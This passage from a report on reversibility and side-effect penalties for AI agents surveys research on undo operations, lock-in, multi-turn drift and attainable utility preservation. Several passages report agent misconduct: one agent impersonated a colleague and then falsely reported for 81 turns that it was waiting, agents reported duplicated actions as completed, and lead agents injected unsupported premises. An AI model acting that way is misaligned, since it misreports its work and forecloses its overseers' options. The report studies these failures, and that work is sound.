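An action's worst effect decides its class, and any call that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. A person can still authorise an R4 action.

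Exact restoration has three conditions: someone has a full record of the earlier state, the actor already has the power to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The rejection notice meets the first condition because the city still has the bid on file, but it fails the third as soon as the contractor receives the email, even before opening it. If only a committee can reopen a rejected bid, it also fails the second. Whether a change is restorable depends on whose powers one considers, so a change that the agent can reverse but the official cannot is restorable only for the agent.

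One of Waghmare and Sufi's conventions can understate the effects of an action that triggers other systems. They classify a tool that exists to send content to outsiders as R4, but they give a tool that changes a record and incidentally sends a notification the class of the record change. An agent that sets a bid's status to "rejected" might therefore be making an R1 change, even if the city's bidding website emails the contractor a second later. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary is unclear. A city should classify the status change by everything it triggers.

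The registry sorts 536 tools on 20 servers into the five classes, rating 62% as having no effect and 21% as irreversible. Many tools already carry simpler labels under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, which lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive or in contact with outside systems. When translated into the five classes, these labels disagreed with the registry on 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. The labels gave a more cautious class than the registry for 85 tools and a less cautious one for 33. Ten tools that the registry rates irreversible were labelled read-only. No combination of labels can express "compensable" (R2), so the labels disagreed with the registry on all 13 comparable tools in that class.

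It is hard to know which side is right. AI systems helped draft the registry, and the only human review came from Sufi, who rated 148 tools, 139 of them by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. Sufi kept the "restorable" label for just one of the 31 tools that had it. The direction of the disagreement is informative, although the comparison doesn't measure the registry's accuracy. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about what outsiders might have seen and who could carry out the recovery, and those assumptions usually raised the rating.

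### When restoring the past destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether particular undo operations work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a colleague then made another change, and the software restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all eight cases, the file returned to its original content and the colleague's work was lost.

A more careful method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since, and otherwise left the decision to a person. A third method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed only the agent's edit when a colleague's edit was in a separate paragraph, but it also left the decision to a person when both had changed the same line. The researchers found the same problem in a database, where deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then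 looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the original state would have passed.

These tests show that restoring the earlier state can be the wrong goal, though they were small, artificial and chosen to expose weaknesses, and they don't measure how often recovery fails. If the agent resets the bid file to Monday's version, it erases the notes the official added on Wednesday. The official wants the file as it would be if the agent had never touched it, which is the kind of baseline used throughout this report to judge foreclosure.

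Recovery can also depend on details that no label captures. When researchers closed and reopened a browser tab containing an unsaved draft in a plain text box, the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox restored the text, but Safari did not. All three browsers lost a draft in a richer editor.

### Changing the request halfway through

The official may also change the request while the agent is still working. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, published in April, ask how well an agent can absorb such a change. They sort actions into four classes: idempotent (which in their usage means leaving the outside world unchanged, like reading a file), reversible, compensable and irreversible. For a task $T$ with a set of available tools $\mathcal{A}_T$, they define the reversibility ratio as the share of tools in the two easy classes:

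$$\rho(T) = \frac{|\{a \in \mathcal{A}_T : a \text{ is idempotent or reversible}\}|}{|\mathcal{A}_T|}.$$

Suppose an action already taken conflicts with the new request. If the action is idempotent, the agent has nothing to undo. If it is reversible, the agent must perform the inverse action. If it is compensable, the agent must compensate for it, which no planning can avoid. If it is irreversible, the agent can't fully meet the new request. These outcomes follow from the definitions, so a smarter agent doesn't help once, for example, a notice has been sent. Better tools would help, and so would taking irreversible steps later.

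They then derive a rule for how far back the agent should go. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, returns to the point just before it, undoes or compensates for what followed, and plans again from there. Stopping short of that point leaves the conflict in place, while going back further discards good work and can only add to the compensation needed.

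To test the rule, Zhai and colleagues ran simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. After the agent took a compensable action, they changed the request in a way that contradicted it. The main results come from 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, which another model scored from 1 to 5.

| How the agent handled the change | Quality | Finished steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Knew about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
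| Undid everything and restarted | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Went back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Carried on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignored it | 1.99 | 0 |

The rule does about as well as a full restart and wastes far less work. Both do much worse than the agent that knew from the start, even though the simulation provided a compensating action for the conflicting step. An official who waits until Wednesday to mention noise should therefore expect a worse result than if they had mentioned it on Monday.

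The reversibility ratio is less useful than the rule because it counts an agent's tools, not how often the agent uses them. If the roofing agent has ten tools and only the one that emails contractors is irreversible, its ratio is 0.9. In a run where it reads 40 bids, writes 12 paragraphs and sends 28 notices, 35% of its steps are irreversible. The ratio would still be 0.9 if it sent no notices and every step could be undone. Zhai and colleagues state that a run of $n$ steps will contain at least $(1 - \rho)n$ irreversible actions on average, but this holds only for agents that use their irreversible tools at least as often, per tool, as their reversible ones.

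Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi class it as irreversible. Both classifications are defensible. Foreclosure depends on whether the official can get the bid back. A correction that arrives within the hour probably makes that possible, but one that arrives after the contractor has signed with someone else does not.

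### Looking for a way back before acting

Instead of giving each tool a fixed class, an agent could look for a way to undo an action before taking it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built software that does this. People first write down, for each tool, which other tool reverses it and under what conditions, or which one compensates for it and at what loss. When an agent proposes an action, POLAR rebuilds the current state from the database and the record of earlier calls. It then works backwards through the proposed calls, most recent first, and looks for an inverse of each that is available in that state. The resulting sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

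$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

An exact inverse scores up to 1, a compensating step scores less, and an irreversible action scores 0. POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or the score is below 0.80.

POLAR, a safeguard based on reversibility, had mixed results. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the six airline agents gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two that had done best without POLAR got worse, as did five of the six shop agents. POLAR repeatedly blocked the shop agents from processing returns and exchanges, even though customers often have good reason to want them and a return undoes a purchase.

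The search for inverses may not have produced the gains. For one airline agent, Kang and colleagues removed nearly all the recorded inverses, so POLAR blocked almost every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. POLAR also never carries out the inverse it finds, so nobody knows how many of these plans would have worked. An official might still find the plan useful to read before approving an action, since "to reverse this, the committee must meet" is more informative than a warning label.

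### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough picture of what agents do in real use. The company, which develops the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public programming interface and had Claude classify them. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. The 73% figure is an upper bound because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

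The 0.8% is far below the 21% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi rate irreversible. Their definition is probably stricter, but they also count tools rather than calls, and an agent may read a thousand files for every email it sends. Nearly half the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where much of the work is file edits that are easy to reverse. An agent that handles a city's purchases could have a very different share of irreversible calls.

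The share of calls that are irreversible is also a poor guide to how many workflows contain one. If irreversible calls were spread evenly at random, a run of 100 calls would contain at least one 55% of the time. If a few agents that send a lot of email made most of the irreversible calls, nearly all other runs would contain none. Anthropic can't tell these cases apart because it has no reliable way to link calls on its public interface into sessions, and it says it can't reconstruct how individual actions combine into longer sequences.

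Anthropic has data on complete sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, which seems sensible for file edits. But an interruption can't stop an email that has already been sent, so users who monitor the agent still need to approve emails in advance.

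### How reversible steps make an irreversible sequence

In a simple enough world, a sequence of actions is safe if each step can be undone. Research on automated planning, such as *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), calls a series of actions that cancels another action's effects a reverse plan. If every step has a reverse plan from the state it produces, the agent can undo the last step, then the one before it, and so on back to the start. This assumes that no time passes, nobody else acts, and undoing uses up nothing scarce.

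Suppose the official will decide at nine on Friday morning and may want the bid with the quietest method. At nine on Monday the agent, which prefers another bid, tidies up by taking three steps:

- It gives up the week reserved for the quiet bid in the school calendar. Getting the week back takes one working day.
- It returns the crane permit, which takes two days to renew.
- It lets the contractor's price guarantee lapse. A new quote takes two days.

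The permit office needs a confirmed week, and the contractor needs a permit before quoting, so the city can't do these jobs at the same time. Write $c_i$ for the time it takes to undo step $i$, $t_i$ for when the agent takes it, and $D$ for the deadline. A check on each call asks whether

$$c_i \leq D - t_i,$$

and all three steps pass, because one or two days is less than the four that remain. The quiet bid stays open only if, after the last step $n$,

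$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \leq D - t_n,$$

and $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$ is more than four. Any two of the steps would have left enough time, so the official loses the bid because of the combination and not because of any one step.

Even steps with no outside effect take time, so an agent that takes only such steps until it is certain can miss a deadline and lose the option to act. In *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026), an agent must decide whether to ship goods before it is certain that the customer's payment will go through. Every tool call, even reading a record, takes simulated time, and after eight minutes the customer cancels and the goods can no longer be shipped. A policy that did nothing irreversible until the payment was final made the right decision in 85% of episodes. But when the payment outcome came only after the deadline, it lost an average of $245 per case compared with a policy that knew the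 outcome in advance.

Even without a deadline, other people's reactions can make a sequence of actions irreversible. Suppose a contractor is holding a crew for the city in both July and August. The agent releases July. It can still reverse this, because the contractor expects the August job and keeps the crew together. Then the agent releases August. If it had released only August, the contractor would have kept the crew for July, but with both months gone, the contractor accepts other work that afternoon. The agent used the same tool both times, but only the second use was irreversible, so a fixed label of "reversible" or "irreversible" on the tool would be wrong for one of them.

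Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, measure how the cost of undoing a step changes with what others have done. In their example, a shopping agent places an order. Getting back to a full basket costs at least 3 units if the seller hasn't shipped the item and at least 12 if it has. The item may sell out each time the agent tries to put it back in the basket, so the worst-case cost has no limit, even if the agent is bound to succeed eventually. They suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking any action without an acceptable limit on its worst-case cost. In standard planning benchmarks, they found a way to undo 900 of 1,871 actions, but a worst-case limit for only 383. Nearly all the unlimited cases came from one benchmark, so the proportion may not carry over to other settings.

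A trigger may also take effect after the agent has checked for it. When a request times out, the agent can look for the result, find nothing and send the request again while the original is still on its way. For the same reason, an agent that finds no trace of a rejection notice should not assure the official that none went out. In Li's tests, leading models duplicated an action in 56% of episodes with such a delay, but almost never when a check could reveal what had happened. Across all the tests, agents that had duplicated something reported the task as completed 90% of the time. The most effective remedy was to have every tool accept an identifying key and ignore repeated requests with the same key, which reduced duplicates from 28% of episodes to 4%.

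Small losses can also add up across agents. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulate 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses. A price alert prompts them all to buy at once. Every purchase passed its own check, yet total losses exceeded the limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. Stopping the agents once losses reached the limit also failed if information about the losses arrived late. Losses stayed within the limit in every run when a shared account reserved each purchase's likely unrecoverable loss before the purchase went through, but this meant rejecting 86% of the purchases prompted by the alert. The researchers assumed the alert and its effect, so the simulation shows how the failure works but doesn't measure how common it is.

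The methods described earlier mostly miss such effects. POLAR scores a run by its weakest step, so ten steps that each cost the city a cancellation fee score no worse than one. Zhai and colleagues assume that a run fits a new request whenever each of its costly actions does, which rules out the roofing examples. Waghmare and Sufi go a little further with an optional guard that treats any outgoing message as R4 once the agent has read data in the same session, unless a person has approved the destination. In recorded attacks, it would have paused all 29 harmful actions that they could identify, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing would have caught 18. The guard required only nine more approvals across 1,209 ordinary runs. But it is designed to detect information leaks, so it would not flag the agent giving up the quiet bid's week, permit and price.

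Reviewing complete runs can reveal these connections. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The rename was easy to reverse, but nobody reversed it, and the agent didn't know anything was wrong. The researchers had a language model analyse 95 failed runs of this general kind. According to that analysis, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35, and in 56 the mistake lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

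It would be better for the roofing agent to check, before each step, what it would take to return to the position before its first step, and whether the official could still do that by Friday. The agent would need to keep a running total of the time and money required, taking into account what other people are likely to do in the meantime. Some AI researchers go further and penalise an agent for every state it makes unreachable. The city can also leave the steps that trigger other systems until last. For example, the agent could write the 28 notices on Monday and leave them in an outbox that the official can open. Until someone presses send, the agent can delete the notices without asking any contractor to come back.

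## Path dependence: how later steps come to rest on earlier ones

Some early steps get harder to reverse even though nobody sends anything, because people and other agents build on them. Suppose that on Monday the roofing agent writes in its notes that the work must happen in the summer holidays. The official never asked for this, and correcting the note would take a minute. By Tuesday the agent has used the note to screen the bids and write its 12 paragraphs, which it could redo in twenty minutes. By Wednesday the official has spent an hour reading them. By Thursday a surveyor has inspected the roof for a method that works only in dry summer weather, and a second visit would take two days.

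The note is as easy to edit on Thursday as it was on Monday, but acting on the correction now costs more than two days. Let $c$ be the cost of undoing a step itself, $J(t)$ the later steps that rely on it by time $t$, and $w_j$ the cost of redoing step $j$. Reversing the step at time $t$ then costs

$$R(t) = c + \sum_{j \in J(t)} w_j.$$

This growing cost is one source of path dependence, which Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the subject, defines as the dependence of outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes and not just on current conditions. Irreversibility is different, since an email is irreversible once it arrives, even if nobody ever builds on it. (Plott's path independence is a separate idea about whether splitting up a menu changes the choice.)

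### How an early accident can settle the outcome

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people who choose one after another between two technologies, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

Suppose ten city departments must each choose format A or format B for storing bids. Five prefer A and five prefer B. Each department values its preferred format at 10 and the other at 8, then adds 1 to either format's value for every department already using it, since shared tools and experience make a format more useful. The departments choose in the order their old software expires.

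| Order | Department prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B |
| 3 | A | 11 | 9 | A |
| 4 | A | 12 | 9 | A |
| 5 | A | 13 | 9 | A |
| 6 | B | 12 | 11 | A |

Four of the first five departments happened to prefer A. That gave A a lead of three, which outweighed the two points by which any department preferred B, so all the remaining departments chose A and it won by nine to one. If four of the first five had preferred B, B could have won by the same margin. If the two kinds of department had taken turns choosing, each format would have had five users.

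If departments keep arriving indefinitely and each is equally likely to prefer either format, one format is certain to gain a lead of three eventually. This takes nine departments on average, if they settle ties by their own preference. The choice stays open much longer when returns are weak. If each user added only 0.1, a format would need a lead of 21, which takes 441 departments on average. If each new user made a format less useful, for instance by overloading its support staff, the leading format would become less attractive and early chance leads would tend to even out.

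Arthur (1983) noted in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that small incentives soon stop working once a format has locked in. An incentive worth slightly more than 1 would persuade the sixth department to choose B. After all ten have chosen, another department that prefers B would need an incentive worth more than 6.

Neither format is better for everyone in this example, but Arthur also described a case where people lock in the worse technology. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Everyone picks A because it is worth more at the time. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next user, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number of adoptions.

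### The keyboard and the three degrees

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the best-known example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter because its metal arms jammed when struck in quick succession. The gunmaker Remington took over production in 1873, and by the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 machines with what became the QWERTY layout. Other designs soon avoided the jamming, but when touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, it was adapted to Remington's keyboard. Firms then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave more typists a reason to learn the layout.

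David noticed that it became cheaper for manufacturers to change the keys on their machines, while retraining typists became more expensive. So the manufacturers adapted to the typists, and the layout stayed in use after the problem it was meant to solve had gone. In the formula above, $c$ fell while the sum of the $w_j$ grew.

David also thought that the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard, and cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, responded that economists were using one term for three claims of very different strength:

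- First-degree path dependence means only that an earlier action affects which choices are available later. It may do no harm, as when the agent picks one of two equally good layouts for its file.
- Second-degree path dependence means that the action turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. The agent might plan the work around a crane company that unexpectedly goes bankrupt on Wednesday.
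- Third-degree path dependence means that people could have recognised and achieved a better outcome, then or now, at a cost lower than the benefit. The agent could have asked the official on Monday whether the work had to happen in summer.

Every foreclosure is path dependence in the first-degree sense, because it removes an option from a later choice. Third-degree path dependence concerns whether anyone should have acted differently.

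Liebowitz and Margolis thought third-degree cases would be rare in markets. In Arthur's second example, B is better if more than 30 people will eventually adopt it and all users share in the later gains. If everyone knows this, they can all choose B from the start. If only B's owner knows it, the owner can sell B below cost at first and recover the money later. Lock-in to A therefore requires that most people see only their own immediate payoff and that nobody who knows more finds a way to profit from that knowledge.

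Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis found the experiments behind David's keyboard figures dubious, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Puffert concludes that Liebowitz and Margolis were right that switching isn't worth the cost, but that history still left us with a somewhat less efficient keyboard. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, found strong support for the view that specific historical circumstances shaped QWERTY's development. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, traced the layout to creative design and business strategy. That makes its origin look less like an accident, though a deliberate choice can also become locked in. Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, cites experimental evidence against lock-in, quoting a laboratory study in which participants never got stuck on the inferior of two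 platforms in sixty rounds of competition, even when it had a large head start.

The small wagons that carried coal on British railways until the middle of the twentieth century are a stronger example of a costly outcome. According to research Puffert describes, replacing them and the equipment built around them would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, regulations required the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and most of the savings would have come only after a large share of the wagons had been replaced. The small wagons disappeared after the government nationalised the coal and railway industries.

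An office workflow may lack the correction that Liebowitz and Margolis expect from markets. Nobody profits from telling the official that the plan rests on a guess, and the official may not know about the guess. If the agent lists its assumptions at the top of the file, the official has a chance to correct them before many people build on them.

### Filters that learn from their own choices

A city that buys many roofs might let its agent learn from the results of past jobs. Suppose small firms do good work 80% of the time, but the first two the city hires both do badly, which has a 4% chance. The agent starts dropping bids from small firms. The city then hires no more of them, so the record stays at two failures out of two and the agent never gets the data that would correct its mistake.

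Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome a system learns from, and the city sees outcomes only for contractors that passed the filter. If the agent overrates a kind of firm, the city hires more of them and learns of the mistake from their bad roofs, but if the agent underrates one, it may never collect the evidence that would change its assessment. More data of the same sort doesn't help, because none of it comes from the excluded firms.

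*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) examined a remedy using 88,666 applications to a large American company. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and 90% of interviews led to no hire. The researchers compared the recruiters' choices with those of two algorithms. A standard algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of receiving and accepting an offer. An exploring algorithm added a bonus for uncertainty, so between two applicants with the same predicted chance, it picked the one whose prediction was less certain. Both algorithms updated their predictions as results came in, but only the exploring algorithm's choices reflected the value of learning.

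| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The study has a selective labels problem of its own, because nobody knows how applicants would have done in interviews they never had. The researchers therefore had to estimate the algorithms' hiring rates, which they did in several ways. One was to reweight the applicants the company had interviewed so that they resembled each algorithm's picks. Another relied on the company's random assignment of applicants to stricter or more lenient recruiters. The algorithms did better than the recruiters under each method.

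The exploring algorithm's hiring rate was five points below the standard algorithm's, so exploration may lower the hiring rate. The study also defines a good applicant as someone the company hires. If the company's interviewers undervalue certain people, an algorithm can select more of them for interviews and still learn to undervalue them.

Exploration is harder with roofing contractors than with job candidates, because every interview reveals something about a candidate, but only the winning contractor builds a roof. If the agent reserves one of the twelve places in the file for an unfamiliar kind of firm, the official gains a real option, but the agent learns how good the firm's work is only if the official hires it. The city could try such firms on small repairs first, so that no school has to risk its whole roof to get better records.

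### Early assumptions in language models

An agent built on a language model can also get stuck on a guess within a single conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages reveal that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

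The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, in over 200,000 simulated conversations. The models scored about 90% on average when they received the complete instruction at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. Scores fell even when the conversation had only two turns. The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between best and worst attempts at the same task grew a lot. The models tended to guess missing details, offer a full solution too early, and then rely too heavily on that solution when more information arrived.

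Newer models still have trouble with long conversations, though how much varies. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), where users also changed their minds, accuracy was up to roughly 30% lower than when the model received one complete request. The largest drop was for DeepSeek V3.2 on database questions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 also struggled more as the changes became more complex. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and found that GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the second follow-up. Harder follow-up questions may explain some of that drop.

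Holding on to an early guess is one possible cause, but models can also lose things they had right. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six mostly older models wrote code while the requirements grew over eight turns. In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, some behaviour that had worked before broke, and later turns rarely restored it. *SEQUOR* (2026) found that models had more difficulty with constraints given one by one than all at once.

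*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026) tried to separate the causes of lower accuracy in multi-turn conversations, using systems that look up documents before answering. Some systems lost accuracy as soon as the question was reworded as a series of clues. Others found the right evidence but failed to use it across turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance, so the loss is not inevitable. For some retrieval methods, consolidating the conversation closed the gap completely.

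The city can use the same remedy with little effort. Once the official has answered the agent's questions, a new agent can start from the original bids and one complete set of instructions. If its shortlist differs from the first agent's, the city should find out why before anyone relies on either list.

### When a lead agent passes on its guess

A mistaken assumption can spread further when one agent directs others. In *DynaFlow* (October 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues trained a lead agent to write short programs that divide a task among sub-agents. Each sub-agent sees only the instructions and inputs that the program gives it. One defect they looked for was "premise injection", where the lead agent states as fact a claim that helps determine the answer but has no support in the task. Another was steering a checking agent towards the expected answer.

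In the roof project, a lead agent could tell one sub-agent to compare prices for summer work, another to draw up a summer schedule, and a third to check that the schedule fits the holidays. All three might do their jobs perfectly. The official would then receive three reports that agree, and might take this as confirmation, even though all three depend on the guess from Monday.

DynaFlow started with 2,257 demonstrations from a stronger model, all with correct final answers. Only 712 of them (32%) remained after a language model screened them for injected premises, biased checking and faulty transfer of information. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that a workflow was sound. However, the screening doesn't show how common injected premises are, because the number rejected combines all three defects and depends on a language model's judgement.

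When the lead agent had to delegate, training on the full set raised its accuracy from 75.9% to 85.5%, and further training on the selected 712 raised it to 88.1%. The researchers say they would need to compare the selection with a random one of the same size to separate its benefit from that of extra training, but they report no such run. One example shows how separate lines of work can expose a mistake. Before training, the lead agent gave a counting problem to a single sub-agent, which made an arithmetic error and answered 59. After training, it asked three sub-agents to count in different ways and a fourth to compare their work and recompute the answer, and all four got 62.

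### Set-based design

If a car maker's stylists settle on a body shape early, engineers design the doors, wiring and factory tools around it, and a later change can force them to start again. Ward, Liker and colleagues (1995), in *The Second Toyota Paradox*, contrasted this approach, which they called point-based, with Toyota's set-based design. Toyota's teams worked on several possible designs in parallel, told each other what range of solutions they could accept, and narrowed their sets as they learned more. Each team was then supposed to stay within its narrowed set, so that other teams could rely on the limits. The paradox was that Toyota delayed decisions and built a seemingly excessive number of prototypes, yet developed cars quickly and efficiently.

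For the roof, the agent could ask the surveyor how much weight the building can bear, the head teacher which weeks are possible, and the finance office how much the city can spend. Perhaps nine of the 40 bids meet all three limits. Until the official chooses, the agent would not start work that suits only one of the nine, and would drop a bid only when a new fact rules it out. Asking the head teacher for a range of weeks would also have exposed the assumption about summer.

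Preparing several options takes more work than preparing one. Suppose a detailed plan for one bid takes ten hours, and the official picks the agent's top-ranked bid 60% of the time. If the agent plans only for that bid in advance and prepares another plan when the official picks a different one, the work takes 14 hours on average, and the official waits for a new plan 40% of the time. If the agent prepares plans for three bids and the official picks one of them 95% of the time, the work takes 30.5 hours on average, and the official waits only 5% of the time. The extra hours may cost little if software does the work, but they are expensive if a surveyor has to inspect the roof three times or three contractors have to keep their crews free. The agent can reduce the expense by doing quick checks on many bids before detailed work on a few.

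The evidence from Toyota is suggestive at best. Ward and colleagues studied how companies worked but did not run a controlled experiment, and Toyota differed from its competitors in many other ways, including its relationships with suppliers. We therefore can't infer from its success how much a city would gain by having its agents work this way. Keeping several options open also gives little protection if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. For example, if the agent has already dropped every bid that would work during term time, having nine summer plans won't help when the official mentions that the school is hosting a summer camp.

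## Attainable utility: measuring what an agent's action puts out of reach

No agent can list in advance every option the official may turn out to want, such as a repair during term time. AI safety researchers faced a similar problem with robots. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room may not think to mention a vase in its path, and the robot may break it by taking the fastest route. A penalty for broken vases would protect only the vases. In the late 2010s, researchers proposed a more general penalty, based on how much an action changes what the agent could achieve afterwards.

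### States, rewards and Q-values

These proposals come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They use a few basic terms:

- A state $s$ is a full description of the situation. For the roof, it would include which bids are live, what the file contains and what day it is.
- An action $a$ is something the agent can do in a state. It leads to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance.
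- A reward is a number that the designer attaches to an action or a state.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now.

The Q-value of an action, $Q(s, a)$, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for completing the file. Asking a contractor for a missing drawing earns nothing now but lets the agent complete the file two steps later. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the Q-value of asking is $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$.

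A goal's attainable utility in a given state is the highest Q-value available there for that goal. It can differ greatly between goals. For example, a robot standing beside a broken vase can still cross the room but can't put flowers in the vase.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step:

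$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is a baseline state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike a strict ban on irreversible actions, a penalty lets the agent take one if the reward is large enough.

If $d$ is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state, it reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking one vase carries the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this measure in a small grid where the agent had to push a box out of its way. Any push was irreversible, because the agent ended up on the other side of the box. Since every route carried the same penalty, the agent took the shortest one and wedged the box permanently in a corner.

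Relative reachability counts how many states have become harder to reach. In a predictable world, let $R(x; y) = \gamma^N$ if the shortest route from state $x$ to state $y$ takes $N$ steps, and 0 if there is no route. If the agent is in state $x$, the baseline state is $b$ and there are $M$ states in all, the penalty is the average loss over every state $y$:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; R(b; y) - R(x; y)\big).$$

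Once the box is wedged in a corner, the agent can't reach any state where the box is somewhere else, so the penalty is now larger for wedging the box than for pushing it aside. With this penalty, the agent took the longer, safer path.

When options are independent of each other, the measure penalizes the first loss more than all later losses combined. Suppose there are three bids, each either live or rejected, nobody can revive a rejected bid, and the number of steps doesn't matter ($\gamma = 1$). An agent that has done nothing can still reach all eight combinations. One rejection leaves four, so the penalty is 0.5. A second rejection raises it to 0.75 and a third to 0.875. With 40 bids, the first rejection still adds 0.5, and the next 27 together add slightly less than that. An agent that has rejected one bid therefore has little reason to hold back the other rejections. Krakovna and colleagues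 suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, but 40 bids have about a trillion combinations to weigh.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), has five steps:

1. The designer gives the agent its main task, with reward $R$, and a set of auxiliary goals $R_1, \dots, R_n$. The agent doesn't have to pursue the auxiliary goals, only to keep track of how well it could.
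2. The agent learns the Q-values for each auxiliary goal.
3. For each action, it compares these Q-values with those of the no-op, written $\varnothing$, which means doing nothing for one step. It adds up the absolute differences.
4. It divides the sum by the total of the Q-values under the no-op, so that the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter.
5. It multiplies the result by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracts it from the task reward.

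In symbols,

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}.$$

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals and the agent is considering an action that would gain 0.2 on its main task.

| Auxiliary goal | Q-value of doing nothing | Q-value of the action | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Second | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 2 |
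| Total | 21 | 15 | 6 |

The penalty is 6, or about 0.29 after dividing by 21. With $\lambda = 1$, the action earns $0.2 - 0.29 = -0.09$, so the agent does better by doing nothing, unless the action leads to further rewards later. The action is worthwhile if $\lambda$ is below 0.7, and Turner and colleagues used 0.67 as their default.

Relative reachability is roughly the special case of attainable utility with one auxiliary goal for each state. More general goals can avoid its odd treatment of the 28 notices. If the auxiliary goals are "keep bid 1 live", "keep bid 2 live" and so on, every rejection adds the same amount to the penalty before scaling.

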